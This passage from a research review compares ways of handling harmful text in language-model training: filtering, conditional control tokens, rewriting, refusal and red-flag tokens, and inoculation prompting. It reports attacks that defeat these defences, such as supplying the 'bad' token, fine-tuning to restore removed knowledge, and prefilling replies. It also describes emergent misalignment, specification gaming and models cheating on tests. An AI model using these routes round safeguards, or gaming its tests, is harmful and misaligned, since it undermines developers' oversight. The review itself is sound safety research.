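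The stories also worked when added only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, giving a rate of 15.2 percent after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they were present from the start. Average scores on seven ability tests were 49 percent for the ordinary model, 48 for the filtered one and 45 for the one with good stories throughout. The researchers trained each model once, so some of this difference may be noise. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task, which models of this size can't do. In another test, the good stories did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

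### Two kinds of success

The studies that favor keeping harmful text measure a model's default behavior, such as how toxic its output is or how often it complies with harmful requests. The strongest results for deletion come from tests of a model's knowledge and of how much training it takes to restore knowledge of a missing subject. Because the two groups of studies measure different things, they can both be right.

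*Deep Ignorance* gives a plausible reason. Insulting someone takes no precise knowledge. A model can put together an insult from words and attitudes found all over the corpus, and no filter can remove all of those. A specific laboratory fact appears in few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. The paper also reports attacks on the models of Maini and colleagues, where deleting harmful text in general did not consistently increase resistance to fine-tuning. The paper's own models, trained without text on one technical subject, were very resistant.

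The results on stories about AI don't fit this division neatly. The test measures behavior, yet deletion improved scores by 14 to 18 points. How an AI system behaves in a crisis may be more like a fact about a character than a general tone such as rudeness, since a model learns it mainly from texts about AI. That would make it easier to delete than rudeness, and easier to replace with better examples.

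The division also changes how to read the earlier experiments on personal data. A home address is knowledge, and it is harmful if the model can reveal it to anyone who asks persistently. Korbak and colleagues measured a default behavior, which was how often models mentioned names and numbers in text they wrote freely. The low score for conditional training therefore doesn't show that a persistent user couldn't extract the addresses in its corpus.

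### Why labels leave the facts in place

Conditional training teaches the model to predict flagged segments as accurately as any others, but with a "bad" token in front. If a segment contains working instructions, the model must learn them to predict it accurately, and it stores them in the same weights as everything else. Harmfulness tags also leave the original text in the corpus. Rewriting that keeps the steps can be worse than tagging, because the model then needs no special token to produce them. Refusal dialogues teach the model the least about how to cause harm, because they usually include the request but not the instructions.

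Once a conditionally trained model's weights are public, anyone can supply the "bad" token, and an attacker who doesn't know about the token can fine-tune the model on a small amount of text from the dangerous subject. Defenses added after pretraining tend to fail quickly under such fine-tuning because the model still has the knowledge, and a conditionally trained model still has it too. Nobody appears to have tried the 10,000-step fine-tuning attack on a conditionally trained model, but there is little reason to expect it to resist the attack as well as a filtered one.

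Marking could in principle let a company that keeps its weights secret serve both the public and vetted users with a single model, which is one advantage over deletion. The company would reserve the "bad" token for vetted users, such as vaccine researchers, who have good reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Rathi and Radford instead suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving vetted users a second model with the knowledge trained back in. But a stolen copy of the single marked model would contain the dangerous knowledge.

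### What a wrong label costs

All of these methods start from a scorer's decision. To examine how good such decisions are, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four filters (two word lists and two classifiers) on English sentences from Common Crawl, the web archive behind most pretraining corpora. C4's creators used one of the word lists. Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged.

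This doesn't mean that nearly nine in ten deletions are mistakes, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and these are harder cases than average. The two students also disagreed on 15 percent of the sentences. But the mistakes followed a pattern. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the C4 word list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The shares were 61.4 percent for women and 47.3 percent for men. Because these shares leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they show which groups the list flags more often than the other filters do, but not how much text about each group a developer would lose.

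The filters also missed things. Among 257,210 sentences that none of them flagged, three models built to screen chatbot conversations marked between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. For one of these models, a third of the cases concerned privacy, which none of the four filters is designed to detect. (The screening models make mistakes too, and the students would have kept 91.3 percent of what they flagged.)

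Unequal filter errors affect each method differently. Suppose a filter flags 16 of every 100 harmless sentences about transgender people and 10 of every 100 about everyone else, roughly the ratio above. Deletion leaves 84 sentences about the first group and 90 about the second, so the model trains on less text about transgender people and probably learns less about them. After conditional training, a model prompted for "good" text mentions them less often, in the same proportion, but it has trained on all 100 sentences and can still interpret a user's messages about them. Rewriting restores the 16 sentences with an explanation of why the topic is sensitive, so the training text attaches warnings to this group more often than to other people. Rewriting seems the most likely of the three to teach a prejudice, because it adds a judgment that the original text didn't contain.

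One sentence in the audit describes how a doctor scrapes a wart to look for tiny blood clots. One classifier flagged it, and a student wanted to keep it for its health information. If a developer deletes it, the model can probably learn the fact from other pages. If the developer scatters harmfulness tags through it and similar sentences, the model learns to predict the tag in descriptions of skin conditions, and a decoder like SafeBeam would steer it away from answering a patient's question.

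Some of these mistakes are easier to repair than others. After deletion, the developer can continue training on the missing text. A model trained on marked text has already seen the content, so a modest amount of fine-tuning on correctly labeled examples might be enough. After rewriting, the developer would have to find the invented warnings and details and train them out of the model, which is harder than teaching it something new.

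When filtering out dangerous knowledge, missing harmful text is a worse mistake than deleting harmless text. Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their labels, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. *Deep Ignorance* therefore deleted too much rather than too little, which was acceptable because it found no measurable harm to unrelated abilities. For toxicity, deleting too much is the worse mistake, because one missed insult among thousands changes little and overzealous filters remove whole communities' writing. A developer who uses one strict threshold for both is likely to delete a lot of harmless text about people to catch insults that the model could have learned elsewhere.

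## Comparison with fine-tuning after pretraining

Most developers let a base model learn whatever the corpus contains and train it to behave well afterwards. Post-training uses a small fraction of the tokens that pretraining does, and a developer can repeat it whenever the rules change. Marking or rewriting the corpus requires deciding the rules before the most expensive stage of training starts. The extra work is worthwhile only if the finished model behaves better than an ordinarily pretrained model with good post-training, or keeps behaving well for longer.

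### Starting the labels late

Korbak and colleagues tested this on their 124-million-parameter models by varying when the feedback began. They took ordinary pretraining runs that had covered 50 or 90 percent of the 3.32 billion training tokens, then trained on the remaining tokens (about 1.66 billion or 330 million) with each of the five objectives that rely on scores. They tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for these runs to make the comparison fair.

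They call this fine-tuning, but the models kept training on the same kind of text as before, now with scores, and never saw example answers to requests. This phase was also unusually long. Two instruction-tuning studies they cite used 0.1 to 1.6 percent of the training budget for fine-tuning, whereas the shorter run here used 10 percent.

On personal data, conditional training from the start ended at 0.0013 detections per character. Fine-tuning for the last 1.6 billion tokens ended at 0.0018, and fine-tuning for the last 330 million ended at 0.0023. (The paper gives the shorter run as 3.3 billion tokens, but that would be the entire training budget and must be a misprint.) In a sample of the maximum length, these scores come to about 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 detections. Korbak and colleagues describe pretraining with labels as two to three times as effective as the shorter run, but the ratio of these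 scores is only about 1.8. Both fine-tuning runs also did worse than full conditional training on toxicity and code style.

The models fine-tuned after pretraining were also easier to attack. On personal data, the automated search for adversarial prompts took ten rounds to push the conditionally pretrained model to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

The fine-tuned models also got less feedback, since they saw only a half or a tenth as many scored tokens as the models trained with feedback from the start. The researchers conclude that a model's alignment depends closely on how much feedback it receives, but their design can't separate the effect of the amount of feedback from the effect of its timing. The late conditional runs were also at a disadvantage because the control tokens were new to a model that had already learned from at least 1.66 billion tokens. Both its behavior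 and its general ability got worse for about the first 100 million tokens after the control tokens appeared, which is nearly a third of the shorter run.

Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which they list among the standard approaches of the time, but left it out because its results were not competitive with those of supervised fine-tuning. The 2023 experiments are therefore good evidence that labeling text throughout training works better than labeling it only late in training, but much weaker evidence that it works better than the kind of post-training a company would use on a chat model.

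### Before and after mathematics lessons

Maini and colleagues made a comparison closer to normal practice. Their instruction tuning, the same for ordinary and safety-pretrained models, deliberately included safety examples, so that the ordinary model would have the benefit of standard safety tuning. They measured the attack success rate before this step, after it, and again after benign fine-tuning on GSM8K. The table puts together the figures they report in different places:

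| Model | Base model | After safety tuning | After mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44% | Near zero | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary sampling | 28.8% | Near zero | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | Near zero | 8.3% |

The paper emphasizes the contrast between 44 and 11 percent for base models, but the 11 percent figure includes the SafeBeam decoder, and the gap is much smaller without it. The middle column is based on the paper's description of a chart, and the ordinary model's rate there may have been nearer 10 percent (see the section on refusal dialogues).

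After that further training, each model's rate was 70 to 90 percent of its base model's rate. The comparison is rough, because the base models completed the opening of a harmful text while the tuned models answered a request. But it suggests that safety tuning lowered the rate only temporarily in all three models, and that safety pretraining changed the level to which it returned. Maini and colleagues say that safety-pretrained models showed only a marginal increase. That fits the SafeBeam row, but a rise from near zero to 23 percent is not marginal.

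This is the best evidence for changing the pretraining corpus, because customers do fine-tune models on harmless data and rarely think about safety when they do. Where the provider controls the fine-tuning, a cheaper remedy may be to add a small share of safety data, which kept compliance low in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Maini and colleagues did not test this, and a company that releases its weights could not enforce it.

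### Teaching a warning token during fine-tuning

A developer can also add special tokens after pretraining. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on conversations in which every answer begins with one of two tokens, one for refusals and one for ordinary answers. For each user message, the model computes the probability of the refusal token. If the probability is above a threshold, the software inserts that token, and the model then usually refuses.

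The operator can make the model stricter by lowering the threshold, without retraining. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse, and an operator can adjust each token separately. Many of these reasons are unrelated to harm. For example, the model should object when a user asks in which year George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*, which is by H. G. Wells. On a test with 1,000 requests the model should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer, training with the token balanced correct and mistaken refusals better than training without it, as long as the training data included some harmless look-alikes.

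The refusal token comes before the answer, so the model judges only the request. An attacker who can write the first words of the reply may get past it. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained models to produce a warning token, the red flag, at any point in a harmful reply. They fine-tuned three open chat models on harmful requests $\hat{x}$ with harmful replies $\hat{y}$, choosing a random position $i$ in each reply for the flag. Training minimizes

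$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha_{1} \sum_{k \le j \le i} \log \pi_\theta(\text{flag} \mid \hat{x}, \hat{y}_{<j}) \;+\; \alpha_{2}\, D_{\text{after flag}} \;+\; \alpha_{3}\, D_{\text{harmless}}$$

The first term makes the flag more probable at every position from a minimum offset $k$ up to $i$. The other two terms are KL divergences from the original model. $D_{\text{after flag}}$ keeps the rest of the harmful reply as probable as it was before, and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ does the same for replies to harmless requests. The constants $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_3$ weight the three terms.

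The red-flag training loss does not train the model to write harmful text more fluently, whereas pretraining with harmfulness tags trains it on the harmful words as well as the tag. Red-flag training also requires a much smaller change than refusal training, because the model only has to raise the probability of one token instead of replacing a whole answer.

The operator's software blocks the reply if the flag's probability passes a cutoff, which Xhonneux and colleagues set at 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third. They say the method does not apply when users hold the weights, since a harmful reply is just as useful with a flag in it. For customers who fine-tune through a provider's interface, they stored the effect of the flag training as a separate small set of weight changes, which the provider can reapply after the customer's training. They report that this restores a significant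 amount of safety.

Maini and colleagues cite both methods as approaches they wanted to improve on. They compared tagging in pretraining with ordinary pretraining followed by instruction tuning on tagged examples. After mathematics fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 8 percent with tagging in pretraining and about 30 percent with tagging only in instruction tuning. They conclude that tags must be used from pretraining onward to survive fine-tuning.

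However, the 8 percent seems to be the 8.3 percent in the table above, which comes from a model that also had rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons in its corpus, so the two models differ in much more than the timing of the tags. Late tagging lowered the ordinary model's rate from 38.8 to about 30 percent, and the changes to the corpus lowered it to between 20 and 23 percent without SafeBeam. Measuring the effect of timing would require pretraining a model on the full mixture without tags and adding them only in instruction tuning. The late-tagged model was also not a full test of red flags, because nobody reapplied the tag training after the mathematics lessons.

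### When to start during pretraining

If safety data belongs in pretraining, there is still the question of when to introduce it. In the timing study by Sam and colleagues, the data came in from the start, after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, or never. They ran one set of models with harmfulness tags and another without. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate:

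| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After instruction tuning | After 20% or 60% | From the start |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | After about 20% | From the start |
| Requests with an adversarial string attached | No noticeable difference | After 20% or 60% |

The right-hand column makes sense except for the last row. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and a model that sees tags for longer has more chance to learn that link. The adversarial strings in the last row reverse the order, which surprised the researchers. Because the attack did not take the decoder into account, this result may reflect the particular attack more than the timing.

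The linear probes in the section on harmfulness tags support the explanation for SafeBeam, since they worked best on models trained with tags from the start. Without tags, an early start helped only a little. But the models that separated harmful from harmless text most clearly were not the safest under ordinary sampling. A model can represent harmful text distinctly and still generate it, unless something in the training or the decoder uses the distinction.

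Adding safety data early only slightly changed how often the models refused everyday requests, and it did not reduce general ability. Average scores on seven ability tests were 37.2 percent with safety data from the start, 36.7 percent when it was added after a fifth of training, 35.6 percent when it was added after three fifths, and 36.1 percent for the safe-only model.

Most of the advantage of the earliest start comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the scores were 12.7, 10.0, 5.8 and 6.0 percent. This could mean that rewritten pages restore facts that a safe-only corpus lacks. But in the tests by Maini and colleagues, adding rewritten text slightly lowered the TriviaQA score. Their scores were all above 30 percent, so the models or the test settings must have differed, and neither result is conclusive.

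Models that start on safety data earlier also see more synthetic text, the confound mentioned in the section on refusal dialogues. A model trains on the new mixture for all 600 billion tokens if it gets safety data from the start, 480 billion if it starts at 20 percent of training, and 240 billion if it starts at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues reply that more synthetic text did not consistently make models safer, but a middle amount could still be best, which would produce the same pattern under ordinary sampling. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same synthetic text and vary only when it appears in training.

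These results seem to conflict with those of 2023, when introducing labels at the start of pretraining worked better than introducing them halfway through. A difference in the first phase may explain this. The 2023 models first learned from raw text, including insults, so they had unwanted behavior to correct when the labels were introduced. In Sam and colleagues' study, the models that started late had trained only on text that scored 0, so starting late did not hurt them. The timing study therefore provides little evidence about how labeling compares with fine-tuning after pretraining. Its "never" model trained only on safe text, and no model in the study trained on raw web text and relied on post-training alone.

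### Asking for the bad behavior during fine-tuning

In October 2025, two groups published separate papers on inoculation prompting, a fine-tuning method for training data that teaches something useful along with something unwanted. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to each training prompt, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

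A company that wants to teach a model about car repair from accurate but rude forum answers could put "Reply like a rude forum regular" before every question in the training data and leave the answers unchanged. The company would hope that the model learns to give the repair advice with or without that instruction, but to be rude only when the instruction is present.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025; not the Meta group behind self-improving pretraining) demonstrated this with a toy example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, still often in capitals. When the prompts instead included an instruction about capitals, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never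 used capitals.

Tan and colleagues then studied emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code, for instance, can make a model more likely to express hostility to humans. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced the broader misbehavior, although the model still wrote insecure code.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) includes a test closer to the case of undesirable web text. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Four of the five training instructions they tried, such as one asking for a very mean and disrespectful response, lowered the model's harassment score compared with a baseline that asked for good behavior only at the time of use. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive,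 perhaps because the judge preferred polite ones.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the bad examples less surprising. Training changes a model most where its prediction was furthest off. Suppose the model gives a certain rude answer a probability of 2 percent after a plain question and 80 percent after the same question with a request for rudeness. If we treat the whole answer as a single choice, training raises its score in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.98 without the instruction and 0.20 with it. The instruction already accounts for most of the rudeness, so the model has little left to learn as a general habit.

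The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behavior before training and how well it worked as an inoculation, and the two correlated at 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth setting, none of the four instructions made the base model cheat on programming tests, since it had never learned to follow instructions. Training with two of them still made the model write correct programs more often than before, even though every training example was a cheat.

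### Conditional training in another form

Reinforcement learning can use the same trick. According to Tan and colleagues, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found it effective against specification gaming, where a model earns its reward in ways the developer did not intend, and called it recontextualization. The name is confusing here, because recontextualization in pretraining replaces the harmful text with a safe version. The fine-tuning method keeps the harmful text and changes what comes before it, which makes it a relative of conditional training:

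$$\text{conditional training: } \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}, c^i) \qquad\qquad \text{inoculation: } \log \pi_\theta(y \mid q, u)$$

On the left, the model predicts a segment $x^i$ given the earlier text and a control token $c^i$. On the right, it predicts a reply $y$ given a request $q$ and an added instruction $u$. In both cases the model learns to produce the bad text, but after a token or instruction that signals it.

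A control token means nothing to a model until the model has seen it many times, whereas a chat model understands an instruction in plain English from the start. To test how much this matters, Tan and colleagues first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to speak Spanish when its instructions include "You are Bob" and to write in capitals when they include "You are Alice". They then used those sentences as inoculations on new data in capitalized Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect. An arbitrary marker can therefore work once the model has learned its meaning, but not reliably.

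After training, a developer supplies the "good" token to a conditionally trained model but supplies nothing to an inoculated one. Supplying nothing works in fine-tuning because the model already answered reasonably politely, and inoculation protects that behavior. In pretraining there is no earlier behavior to protect. Without its token, a conditionally trained model has to infer the kind of text from the preceding words, so it will continue an abusive thread with abuse.

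### Where inoculation leaks

An inoculated model has still learned the bad behavior and can show it when its input evokes the training prompts. Tan and colleagues could elicit the unwanted traits fairly easily with instructions that had not appeared in training. One model trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned when told that it writes insecure code, which is not a request for hostility. The paper gives this instruction as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. If the second is right, the problem is more serious, because a customer might well write that. Without any such instruction, the models still gave misaligned answers very occasionally.

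A conditionally trained model can similarly produce undesirable text when someone supplies the "bad" token. But a company can remove that token from user input, which it can't do for every English sentence that might resemble an inoculation prompt.

Small changes in wording can also make the method fail. In a test of whether models agree with users too readily, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that the prompts for emergent misalignment often failed to bring out the unwanted trait before training, possibly because the model was rejecting harmful requests. If so, better safety training would make inoculation prompts harder to write. The researchers generated ten rephrasings and kept the best, which tells the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor.

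Inoculation can also weaken behavior the developer wanted. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it worse at learning to write in capitals, though a smaller open model did not show this effect. Wichers and colleagues applied their prompts to clean data and found no significant loss on the main tasks, but the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general.

Inoculation is attractive to a developer with an ordinary base model because it needs no new pretraining run or rewritten corpus. But it covers only the fine-tuning data and doesn't change what the base model learned from the web. None of these experiments tests whether an inoculated model keeps its good behavior through later harmless training, the setting where the pretraining methods did best.

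### Comparisons nobody has run

None of the studies in this section compares marked or rewritten pretraining with strong modern post-training. Korbak and colleagues dropped their reinforcement learning runs. Maini and colleagues and Sam and colleagues used a single round of supervised instruction tuning, with no reinforcement learning or training on pairs of better and worse answers afterwards. More thorough post-training might remove most of the difference between models trained on the different corpora. It might also leave that difference in place, if the effects of the extra training wear off as easily as those of the first round did.

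Few studies have tested deliberate harmful fine-tuning either. In the Tsinghua test, the released SafeLM model held up no better than an ordinary one. SafeLM's corpus included both rewritten text and refusals. Nobody appears to have published results of the same test on models that differ only in one of these, or on a conditionally trained model.

Larger models could favor either approach. Korbak and colleagues cite research showing that larger models are more resistant to forgetting their training data, which would make correction after pretraining harder and intervention during pretraining more valuable. Larger models also understand instructions better, which should make post-training and inoculation more effective. Tan and colleagues could test inoculation on GPT-4.1 because fine-tuning it requires only access to OpenAI's interface. Testing the pretraining methods requires a complete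 pretraining run for every variant, and the comparisons with fine-tuning described here use models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Google used toxicity tokens in PaLM 2, a far larger model, but published no comparison with fine-tuning alone.
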